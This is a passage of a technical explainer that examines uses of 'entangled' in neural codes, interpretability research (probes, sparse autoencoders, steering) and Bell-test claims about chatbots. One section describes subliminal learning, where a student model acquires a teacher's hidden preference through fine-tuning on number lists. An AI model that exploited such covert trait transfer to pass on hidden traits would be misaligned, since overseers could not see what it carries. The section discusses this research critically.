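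French and dogs, with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), fail this test. A classifier that learned to detect French from texts without dogs has a threshold of 0.5, and a dog raises its score by 0.6, so it will label an English text about a dog as French. It would pass if it were trained on texts with and without dogs, or if a dog raised the score by only 0.4. The code is still disentangled by the general definition of Higgins and colleagues, because each feature changes the activations along its own direction and those directions don't have to be perpendicular.

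Bernardi and colleagues also use a parallelism score, which measures whether a variable changes the activations in the same direction under different conditions. Adding French always adds (1, 0), so French has the maximum parallelism score of 1, although its CCGP is at chance. They warn about such cases, including skewed arrangements like this one and arrangements in which the test points lie much closer together than the training points.

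Exclusive-or can still be readable when CCGP is high. An example is the four-axis code in its rotated form, with the constant removed and the number that depends on both factors shrunk to half its relative size, which gives (x, y, xy/2). The sign of the third number still gives exclusive-or. A classifier for colour trained on the left learns the weights (1, 0, −0.5). On the right, its output is x − x/4 = 0.75x, which always has the correct sign. The output would fall to zero only if the third number had its full size. Bernardi and colleagues describe the same compromise as a distorted square, and found in simulations that it works for a wide range of distortions.

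### What the test found in monkeys

To see which kind of code the brain uses, Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys, 629 of them in the hippocampus and the rest in two areas of the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image reversed without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of a hidden context. Once they had seen one or more images in the new context, they performed above chance on those they had not yet seen in it, so they did more than relearn each image separately.

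Context, action and reward give eight kinds of trial, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. For each division, the researchers trained a linear classifier on three kinds of trial from each group and tested it on the remaining two. They also trained ordinary decoders on all eight kinds.

In all three areas, ordinary decoding succeeded for most of the 35 divisions, but few divisions had a CCGP above chance. Just before an image appeared, CCGP for context was above chance in all three areas. After it appeared, a decoder could still read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, but CCGP there fell to chance, its level in the four-axis code. CCGP for context was higher in the hippocampus during this period.

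In this task, an image that requires a release in one context requires a hold in the other, so the correct action is an exclusive-or of image and context. A linear readout of the action therefore needs a direction that depends on both image and context. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that this kind of mixing explains the change, but the decision happened too quickly for them to measure the geometry during it.

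None of the areas used a perfectly disentangled code. The researchers simulated codes with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, adjusted to match the recordings' CCGP. A linear decoder could read fewer of the 35 divisions from these simulated codes than from the real neurons. The recorded activity looks more like the distorted square, in which several variables generalise and many combinations are still readable.

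The link to behaviour is less certain. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context fell significantly in every area, while the fall in ordinary decoding accuracy was not significant. But in the two prefrontal areas the falls were about the same size, 0.069 and 0.065 for CCGP against 0.063 and 0.053 for decoding, and the decoding estimates were about three times as uncertain. So the comparison doesn't show that mistakes depend on the code's geometry rather than on how much information about context it contains. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that a monkey could solve the task with a large look-up table and no abstract code for context.

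### The same test in neural networks

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. There are 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups, and a linear decoder could read all of them almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer. Only the two splits the network was trained on had a cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) significantly above chance.

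In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) have since given a text version of the monkey task to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The stimuli were nonsense words such as "baf", and the correct response to each, "left" or "right", switched when the context reversed. They separated the sessions by whether the model applied the reversal to other words after one error. They then trained classifiers for context on one pair of words and tested them on another pair.

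| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding of context | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| CCGP of context across words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score of context | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Decoding of word identity | 0.992 | 0.994 |

Zeng and Wang interpret the higher CCGP as a more disentangled code that supports inference. But ordinary decoding of context improved almost as much, so part of the increase may just reflect context becoming easier to decode. In sessions where the model failed to generalise, context already had a CCGP of about 0.90 before the next word appeared, so an abstract code was not enough for inference.

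Their interventions are stronger evidence. Fine-tuning on other sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2 to 76.1 percent, and CCGP for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666. In a separate experiment, they trained models only to make each variable's coding directions parallel, and the share rose to 43.2 percent. This suggests that the geometry affects behaviour. But calculating the parallelism penalty requires knowing each trial's context, so the training may also have taught the models which trials belong together.

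### The answers side by side

The table below gives every result for the five codes. In the last column, chance is 50 percent and the two test inputs count equally.

| Code | Entangled vectors? | Separable labellings, out of 16 | Disentangled? | Superposition? | CCGP for the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair code, (a, b) | No possible split | 14 | Yes | No | 100% |
| Four-axis code | No | 16 | No | No | 50% |
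| Bell code | Yes, 1 bit each | 16 | No | No | 50% |
| Corner code, (x, 0, 0, y)/√2 | Yes, 1 bit each | 14 | Yes | No | 100% |
| Difference code, f₁ − f₂ | No possible split | 6 | No | Yes, if the features are rare | 50% |

The difference code has only six separable labellings because "neither" and "both" produce the same number. The labelling by f₁ is not one of them, but it becomes separable if "both" never occurs.

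Many inferences that sound reasonable fail in one of these small codes:

| Inference that fails | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| No vector is entangled, so the code is disentangled | Four-axis code |
| Every vector is entangled, so the code is not disentangled | Corner code |
| Every labelling is separable, so the code is disentangled | Four-axis code |
| A probe reads a factor perfectly, so it will still work when another factor changes | Four-axis code, with a probe trained only at b = 0 |
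| The code is disentangled, so a probe will generalise | French and dogs |
| A probe generalises, so the code is disentangled | (x, y, xy/2) |
| Features are in superposition, so the code is not disentangled | French and dogs |
| Features are in superposition, so no linear map recovers them | French and dogs |
| A linear regression reconstructs a feature badly, so no linear classifier can detect it | Difference code, if the features never occur together |

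Some of these inferences hold with an extra assumption. If a code is disentangled and a factor has only two values, a linear probe can read that factor, because the factor's part of the code takes two different values. The probe can fail when the factor has more than two values. For example, if one number stores four positions as 0, 1, 2 and 3, no threshold separates the two middle positions from the two at the ends.

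If the parts of a disentangled code are also at right angles, the shift u · w is zero, so a classifier for a two-valued factor generalises perfectly. With noisy activations, right angles may not be enough, because noise that is stronger in some directions can tilt the learned boundary.

Superposition rules out disentanglement when there are more independent features than dimensions. Good generalisation implies, without any extra assumption, that the property is linearly separable, because a classifier that works at both b = 0 and b = 1 separates all four points.

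### From product vectors to a disentangled code

Unentangled vectors lead to a disentangled code in one important case, when the numbers are probabilities. Suppose a network stores a probability for each of the four kinds of picture. If the object is red with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.5, and these are independent, the four probabilities are (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). The grid has rows (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4), which is a product. The row sums give 0.2 and 0.8 for the colours, and the column sums give 0.5 and 0.5 for the positions. The list (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) is a direct sum with one part for each factor, and multiplying the parts restores the original grid, so no information is lost.

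If the factors are correlated, the same step loses information. The probabilities (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) mean that the object is either blue and on the left or red and on the right. The row and column sums are all 0.5, the same as for four equally likely pictures. The grid's rank of two reflects an ordinary statistical correlation, not quantum entanglement.

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested which of the two forms networks learn. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel and combined the five outputs at each step into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. A code for the joint probabilities would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a code with a separate part for each process would need only 5 × 2 = 10.

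After a small transformer was trained on independent processes, 11 dimensions contained 95 percent of the variation in its activations. The joint code would have needed 135. The main model had only 120 dimensions, so it had no room for the joint code, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The parts of the activations for different processes were nearly perpendicular.

The transformers first learned separate parts even when this made their predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the correct probabilities for the five processes depend on each other. The activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With enough noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions as the models learned the correlations. The data were synthetic and the main model had four layers, so the preference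 for separate parts may be weaker in large language models, whose training text doesn't come from a known set of independent processes.

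## Claims that features inside a model are entangled

Researchers have to estimate the features in a trained language model and their directions, whereas both were known in the small codes above. When researchers report that two features are entangled, they usually mean that the features' directions overlap, that the features tend to be active on the same inputs, that they share neurons, or that changing one changes the other.

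### Four measurements and their remedies

| What "entangled" means | Measurement | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | Inner product of the two feature directions | A wider dictionary (set of learned directions), as in a sparse autoencoder, or a wider layer |
| Correlated activity | Correlation between the features' values over a set of inputs | Different data, in which the features vary independently |
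| Shared neurons | How much each neuron's output changes with each feature | A change of basis, if the directions are at right angles |
| Side effects of an intervention | Change one feature and record what happens to the other | None known that works in general |

Each remedy can leave the other problems in place. A change of basis can give French and dogs separate coordinates, but it doesn't change how often they occur together. If half the texts are French and half are English, and 90 percent of the French texts and 10 percent of the English texts mention a dog, the two features still have a correlation of 0.8.

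Balancing the texts would remove the correlation between the French and dog features, but it wouldn't change the network's weights. If the features' directions were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their inner product would still be 0.6. A wider autoencoder dictionary has room for both directions, but training can't recover them from data where the features never vary separately. If every French text mentions a dog and no English text does, the activations are always (0, 0) or (1.6, 0.8), and an autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly with one direction.

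Side effects can remain after all three remedies. Suppose French and dogs each have their own neuron, with values f and d, and the texts are balanced. A later layer gives French words a score of f and animal words a score of d + 0.5f. Because of that layer's weights, raising f by 1 raises the animal score by 0.5, even though the features don't overlap, correlate or share neurons. A researcher could cancel this side effect by also lowering d by 0.5, but only after finding out what the later layer does.

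### Four concepts in two language models

Mueller and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, tested whether such measurements agree in practice. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). In the training sentences, they controlled the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain, from none to complete. The four concepts varied independently in the test sentences.

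They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, two open language models, and trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. The simplest kind is a ReLU autoencoder. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k most active directions for each input. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between two sentences' activation vectors.

The four concepts have 11 possible values. A probe for each value was almost always right about that value and no better than chance on the values of other concepts. To compare probes with autoencoders, Mueller and colleagues found the autoencoder direction whose activity correlated best with each value and averaged these correlations. Probes scored well above the autoencoders until the correlation in the training sentences reached about 0.9, when the probes' scores fell sharply. The shift autoencoders' scores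 stayed level even at perfect correlation.

The researchers also scored the autoencoders with DCI-ES. Every kind scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most directions responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several directions. For most kinds, giving a probe more than about ten directions helped little.

These results suggest that changing one concept should leave the others alone. To test this, the researchers took the best-correlated autoencoder direction for each value, set it to five times its maximum activity in the training data, and let the model finish its computation. A probe on the last layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that a value is present divided by the probability that it is absent.)

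Selectivity is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in all values of other concepts. Independence is the same change divided by the sum of the effects that other concepts' directions have on the intended value. The table gives the average scores.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
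|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. There are seven to nine unintended changes, so each is on average 40 to 50 percent as large as the intended change. A direction that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. Steering therefore moved the target value more than it moved the others on average, but it usually moved the others considerably too. Some individual values did better, and the highest independence score was 1.67.

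When the correlation in the training data rose from 0.1 to 0.9, six of the twelve averages went up and six went down. Less correlated training data therefore did not reliably make steering more selective.

The researchers also steered two directions at once and found that the result almost perfectly matched the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). Mueller and colleagues conclude that the directions act on separate subspaces, but additive effects don't establish this. If steering "science" raises the score for positive sentiment by 0.4 and steering "positive" raises it by 1, then steering both raises it by 1.4 in any linear computation, however much the two directions overlap. The R² does support their more important conclusion, that a lack of interaction between two features doesn't make either of them selective.

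The size of the side effects is less certain than their existence. Setting a direction to five times its maximum may push the model into states it does not normally reach, and each intervention used only one direction for a concept spread over several. When the researchers instead chose directions by their estimated effect on the last layer, the effects were larger and slightly less selective. Some side effects may also be correct behaviour. If scientific writing in a model's original training text is mostly neutral, making a text more scientific should make positive sentiment less likely. The study covers only four simple concepts in artificial sentences, and the researchers steered autoencoder directions but not probe directions.

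Even so, it clearly shows that being able to read each concept does not imply that the concepts are disentangled, if "disentangled" means that one can change them separately. A probe tests what a layer contains, but the effect of steering also depends on how later layers use that information.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels by the evidence each claim needs. The table gives sentences typical of each level.

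| Level | What the evidence has to show | Typical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a stated predictor that ignores the activations | "The layer contains information about tense." |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to within a stated error | "Tense is linearly decodable." |
| 3. Identification | The method finds the feature's own direction, apart from order, sign and scale | "This is the model's past-tense direction." |
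| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations | "The autoencoder keeps what the model needs." |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | "The model uses this direction to write in the past tense." |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | "The model chooses the verb form by combining these two features." |

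Shi and colleagues don't assume that passing one level implies passing the levels below it. For example, an autoencoder that copied its input would pass level 4 perfectly without identifying any features.

The statement "these features are entangled" can be a claim at several levels. Testing a claim about correlated activity requires the features' values (level 2), testing a claim about overlap requires their directions (level 3), and testing a claim about side effects requires an intervention (level 5). The probes in the study of four concepts support claims at level 2. The steering results are evidence at level 5, at least for the model's last layer, and they show that success at level 2 doesn't carry over to level 5.

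"The autoencoder disentangles superposition" is harder to assign to a level. It could mean that the autoencoder recovers the values of overlapping features (level 2), or that its directions are the ones the network uses (level 3). Many readers will assume level 3. Researchers often report accurate reconstruction as evidence, but it doesn't establish level 3. The directions in the original layer also overlap as much as before, although the sentence suggests that the network has changed.

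### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has identified real features, first using artificial activations. Each was a vector of 100 numbers, made as a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. The researchers gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity.

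When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder found 99.9 percent of them. The other three kinds of autoencoder found almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, each of the four explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

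The true features of real models are unknown, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. In one restricted version, the directions stayed fixed at random values, and training adjusted only when and how strongly to use them. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine (the inner product of two directions of length 1) of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

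The autoencoders whose directions stayed near their starting values explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones. They scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, on a test of how well short descriptions predict when a direction is active. They did at least as well as the fully trained ones on a test of editing, where one edit might be to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

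These autoencoders could learn a great deal, because "near" is a loose limit here. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, after which it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature that was at right angles to its starting value. The closest match to a given feature among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the sizes used for Gemma-2-2B, has a cosine of only about 0.09.

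Completely fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did clearly worse on two of the tests. They explained 58 percent of the variance, and they scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained directions. But a probe that used only one direction reached 70 percent accuracy with either kind, where guessing gives 50 percent. With so many directions to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

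Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. The results with fixed directions support that reading, because reconstruction and editing can partly distinguish learned directions from random ones, while the one-direction probe could not. None of these scores is enough for a level 3 claim, since the tests on artificial data show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features.

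### Identical features that look different

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by giving both the same inputs and measuring how similar their responses are. To compute one common measure, linear centred kernel alignment, they subtract each network's average response, make a table of the inner products between its responses to every pair of inputs, and compare the two tables.

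Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, prove that this score can be low for networks with identical features. If the features are independent and equally variable, then with enough inputs the score for networks A and B approaches

Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)(bᵢ · bⱼ) ÷ √[Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)² × Σ (bᵢ · bⱼ)²]

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions of feature i in the two networks, and the sums run over all ordered pairs of features. The score therefore depends on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has.

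Suppose both networks store the same four features in two neurons. Network A puts features 1 and 2 in opposite directions along the first axis, and features 3 and 4 in opposite directions along the second. Network B pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 instead. In both networks, a ReLU decoder recovers every feature unless two opposite features occur together. The similarity is only 4/8, or 0.5.

Suppose network C has features 1, 2 and 3, and network D has features 1, 2 and 4, with one neuron for each feature. The numerator is 2 and the denominator is 3, so the similarity is 0.67. C and D therefore score higher than the networks with identical features, even though they differ in one of their three features.

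Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. For n features arranged at random in m dimensions, the expected similarity is roughly m/(m + n), or about 0.09 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Networks with similar training may arrange their features in related ways and score higher. The researchers also trained pairs of small networks to compress and recover the same sparse features. As compression increased, the similarity of their activations fell, but the similarity of the recovered features stayed near 1 until the layer became too narrow to recover them.

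In pretrained vision and language models, replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's values also raised the similarity. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar increases between vision networks, and between networks and brains. These increases are consistent with superposition, but they could also occur because a sparse autoencoder gives a linear regression many more numbers to predict from. Autoencoders with fixed random directions would be a useful control too.

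A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned different features, because the score compares their activations rather than the features themselves.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) use "entangled" mainly for side effects. They suspect that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to split a single concept into redundant pieces, which they call fracture, and to let pieces of unrelated concepts interfere with each other. In their example, changing the neurons that control hair colour in an image generator also changes the background foliage.

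Their main evidence is a comparison of two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the complete behaviour of every neuron can be drawn as a picture too. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 variants at a time. The researchers then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the same image.

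The evolved network's neurons show symmetrical shapes from an early layer onward, and changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the output, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

The trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues examined the directions of greatest variation instead of single neurons, and when they changed the weights along random directions. For this network, that is a good answer to the objection that a different basis might reveal tidier features.

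The comparison shows that identical outputs can come from very different internal organisation, but it is less clear how far the result extends. People had chosen the skull's ancestors over many generations, which favours networks in which small changes produce interesting images. The trained network had to reproduce only one image, so its training didn't favour being easy to vary. A language model learns from many different texts, which may favour reusable concepts in a way that a single picture doesn't.

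The paper's evidence from GPT-3 is weaker. The model correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. Its answers therefore depended on the objects, but this doesn't show that it had two separate mechanisms for adding, because a single mechanism could also fail if it received worse information about the birds. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such failures can disappear in larger models but argue that the internal disorder may remain, which means that good performance can't refute the hypothesis.

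Interventions could test the hypothesis more directly. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which is sympathetic to it, describes representations that are equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention.

### Token entanglement and subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a teacher model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those lists also comes to prefer owls. In 2025, *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposed that "token entanglement" explains this. As *Was it owl a dream* summarises the idea, a language model must score a large vocabulary from an activation vector with fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Some unrelated tokens therefore become linked, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers.

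The argument from dimensions shows that some token vectors must overlap, but not that "owl" overlaps with a particular number or that the overlap transfers a preference. Velmurugan's *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separated four possible meanings of "token entanglement" and measured each for 18 animals in two sizes of Llama 3.1. To measure control, Velmurugan copied the activation vector at the answer position from one number prompt into another and recorded which prompt the answer then followed.

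| Measurement | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between animal-to-number and number-to-animal scores | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Correlation between the similarity of output vectors and behaviour | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| How well the answer can be read from the activations, averaged over depth | 0.259 | 0.269 |
| How far the copied activations control the answer, averaged over depth | 0.254 | 0.540 |

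The first and third rows show no clear change between the models. In the larger model, the overlap of output vectors predicts behaviour less well, but the copied activations take control much earlier in the network. Halfway through, their control is 0.773, compared with 0.038 in the smaller model. A claim that "token entanglement increases with scale" would therefore be false, unresolved or true depending on the measurement.

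Velmurugan also found a misleading result in two Qwen models, which split numbers into separate digits. Averaging the score per digit gave positive correlations of 0.097 and 0.233 between animals and numbers. Both correlations became slightly negative when he compared only numbers of the same length.

His models were not learning during the experiments, so the results don't explain how a student acquires a preference. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* studied training and found that the transfer depends on a small set of "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. It doesn't need token entanglement across the whole vocabulary.

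*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found the effect noisy and very sensitive to context. (LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices.) The paper describes the preference as "entangled with the teacher digit distribution", which is a claim about correlations in the training data, whereas Zur and colleagues claim that the entanglement is in the model's vocabulary. Evidence against one claim may be irrelevant to the other.

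### Entanglement in deployed systems

Engineers also use the word "entangled" for whole systems. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes a model's input signals as entangled because changing one can change how the model uses all the others. The paper calls this the "changing anything changes everything" principle.

Suppose a model estimates the temperature from two thermometers with independent errors of the same typical size. The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If an engineer replaces the first thermometer with one whose errors are half as large, the best weights become 0.8 and 0.2, so the second thermometer's weight should fall even though that thermometer hasn't changed.

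"Feature" in this setting usually means an input to the model, not a direction in its activations, so a sparse autoencoder doesn't help test for this kind of entanglement. An engineer tests for it by changing one input, retraining the model and checking how its weights and errors have changed.

### Rewriting three published claims

Korznikov and colleagues write that high accuracy on a common probing test shows that "the latents effectively capture the target concept in a disentangled manner". (Latents are the values an autoencoder assigns to its directions.) Their results support the narrower claim that a probe using one autoencoder direction classified concepts such as sentiment and news topic with 70 percent accuracy, and did equally well when the directions were fixed at random. Accuracy on one concept doesn't show disentanglement, because the direction may also respond to other concepts.

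The abstract of *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* describes training autoencoders "to disentangle superposition in toy models". A clearer version would be: "We trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of toy models. Similarity scores between the models usually rose when we compared the autoencoders' values instead of the models' neurons." To claim that the autoencoders identified the features, one would also report how many of the known feature directions they found.

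Mueller and colleagues summarise their steering results as "suggesting entangled mechanisms". For one of their autoencoders, they could instead write: "We set the Top-K direction for each concept value in Gemma-2-2B to five times its maximum. On average, the intended change was 0.45 times the total change in the values of other concepts." This version omits mechanisms because the experiment measured effects at the last layer without tracing the computation that produced them.

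### When the word is harmless

"Entangled" is also an ordinary English word for things that are hard to pull apart, so writers don't always need to define it. It does no harm when the rest of the sentence explains what happens, as in the example of hair colour and foliage. The same is true in a title or introduction if the paper then gives its measurements, as Mueller and colleagues do with independence and selectivity.

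Using "entangled" loosely becomes a problem when someone has to act on the claim. An engineer who reads only that a model's sentiment and domain features are "entangled" might reasonably train a wider autoencoder, collect balanced texts or rotate the basis. All three could fail if the problem is that steering one feature changes the other.

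## Claims that language models show quantum entanglement

Some researchers apply the physical meaning of entanglement to language models. They ask a chatbot questions, treat its answers as measurement results and compare them with Bell's inequality, which physicists use to show that two particles are entangled.

### The CHSH test

The usual form of the inequality is the CHSH test, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969. It needs a system with two parts. One experimenter measures the first part and chooses between two settings, A and A′. Another measures the second part and chooses between B and B′. Every result is either 1 or −1. For each pair of settings, they multiply the two results and average the products over many runs. This average, E, is 1 if the results always agree and −1 if they always differ. The four averages give

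S = E(A′, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A, B′) − E(A, B)

Suppose in each run the first part has fixed answers a and a′ to its two settings, and the second has fixed answers b and b′. The sum for that run is a′(b′ + b) + a(b′ − b). One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the sum is 2 or −2. S therefore can't go above 2 or below −2, however the answers vary from run to run.

Entangled qubits can exceed this limit. If two qubits in the Bell state (00 + 11)/√2 are measured along reference directions that differ by an angle d, then E = cos 2d. Let A′ be at 0 degrees, A at 45, B′ at 22.5 and B at −22.5. Three of the pairs are 22.5 degrees apart, so their E is 0.71. A and B are 67.5 degrees apart, so theirs is −0.71. This makes S equal to 2√2, or about 2.83, the highest value that any quantum state can produce when each part is measured separately.

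The limit of 2 holds only if the answer a is the same whether the other experimenter chooses B or B′. If the setting on one side can influence the result on the other, S can be as high as 4 without any quantum effect. Physicists rule out this influence by keeping the two parts far apart. They can also check for it in the data, because the share of 1s on one side (the marginal) should stay the same when the setting on the other side changes.

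If two copies of a language model run separately on ordinary hardware and neither receives the other's setting, each answer depends only on that copy's own input and on random numbers, which the copies may share. These are fixed answers in the sense above, so S can exceed 2 only through sampling error. A reliable value above 2 would show that the two sides weren't isolated.

### Animals and their sounds

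Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini a test that two of the researchers had earlier given to people. The two "parts" are the concepts Animal and Acts in the phrase "The Animal Acts". Setting A offers a choice between horse and bear, and A′ between tiger and cat. B offers growls or whinnies, and B′ snorts or meows. The first option of each pair counts as 1 and the second as −1. For each pairing of an animal setting with a sound setting, the respondent picks the best example of "The Animal Acts" from the four possible combinations, rather than choosing the animal and the sound separately.

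The table shows the most common answers from 81 people and the average of the two chatbots' answers.

| Choices offered | People | ChatGPT and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Horse or bear, growls or whinnies | Horse whinnies 63%, bear growls 26% | Horse whinnies 50%, bear growls 50% |
| Horse or bear, snorts or meows | Horse snorts 59%, bear snorts 30% | Horse snorts 100% |
| Tiger or cat, growls or whinnies | Tiger growls 78% | Tiger growls 100% |
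| Tiger or cat, snorts or meows | Cat meows 67% | Cat meows 100% |

S was 2.42 for the people (p = 0.017 when tested against a true value of 2). For the chatbots it was 4, which Aerts and colleagues interpreted as "a much stronger entanglement" between the two concepts.

But 4 is well above 2.83, the most that separate measurements on an entangled state can produce. A program that always prints the same four answers, "horse whinnies", "horse snorts", "tiger growls" and "cat meows", also scores 4, using only four facts about animals. Aerts and colleagues concede that two models are too few for statistical significance, but expect other models to stay close to the maximum. They are probably right, since most language models can match common animals to their sounds.

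The journal version, *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2026), adds larger samples. The researchers had GPT-5.5 Thinking and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each question 81 times with a prompt that encouraged imagination and originality, and 81 times without that encouragement.

| Model | S, imaginative prompt | S, neutral prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
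| ChatGPT | 2.25 | 3.09 | 2.67 |
| Gemini | 2.12 | 4 | 3.06 |

(The answers printed for ChatGPT's neutral prompt actually give 3.53. A likely reason is that the 22 percent for "cat growls" ended up in the column for "cat whinnies".)

Aerts and colleagues use the averages to argue that the models resemble people. But the quantum limit of 2.83 applies to each experiment separately, and ChatGPT's average is below it only because it combines a value above the limit with one below it. The lower values are also weak evidence that S exceeds 2. If ChatGPT's 81 answers to each question were independent, the standard error would be about 0.17, which puts 2.25 only one and a half standard errors above 2. The answers probably weren't independent, because the researchers collected them in eight sessions with many repetitions each.

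The preprint's abstract says the results indicate "quantum entanglement" in the tested concepts. The journal version replaces this with a weaker claim, a "non-classical probability model".

### When one question changes the answer to the other

In this experiment, the choice of sounds strongly affects the choice of animal, and the reverse is also true:

| Answer | Other choice offered | People | ChatGPT and Gemini, 2025 |
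|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, not bear | Growls or whinnies | 68% | 50% |
| | Snorts or meows | 62% | 100% |
| Tiger, not cat | Growls or whinnies | 86% | 100% |
| | Snorts or meows | 23% | 0% |
| Growls, not whinnies | Horse or bear | 31% | 50% |
| | Tiger or cat | 86% | 100% |
| Snorts, not meows | Horse or bear | 89% | 100% |
| | Tiger or cat | 25% | 0% |

People who can choose "meows" tend to choose the cat. This is the influence between settings that a Bell test has to exclude.

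Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala have made this objection to Bell tests in psychology. They propose raising the limit by the amount that the changing marginals could explain. Suppose all answers are fixed in advance except the few that must change to produce the observed marginals. Changing one answer from −1 to 1 alters the sum for that run by at most 2 and the run's contribution to the average answer by 2. S can therefore reach 2 plus the total change in the four average answers, and only a higher value needs another explanation.

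For the 81 people, the four shares change by 6, 63, 56 and 64 percentage points, a total of 189 points, or 1.89. The average answers change by twice as much because answers are scored −1 or 1, so the limit rises to 5.78, far above the observed 2.42. In the preprint's chatbot data, the corrected limit is 8. Since S can never exceed 4, no result with marginals like these could exceed the corrected limit.

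Aerts and colleagues reply that the condition on signals between the two sides concerns places in space, while they study how meanings combine. They cite Schrödinger's point that the parts of a joint system may have no independent states, and say that words behave differently in combination than alone. They also point out that the measurements can be entangled as well as the state. In physics, an experimenter can measure two qubits together to find out which of the four Bell states they are in, and no pair of separate measurements can do this. Picking one phrase from a list of four does look more like one joint measurement than two separate ones.

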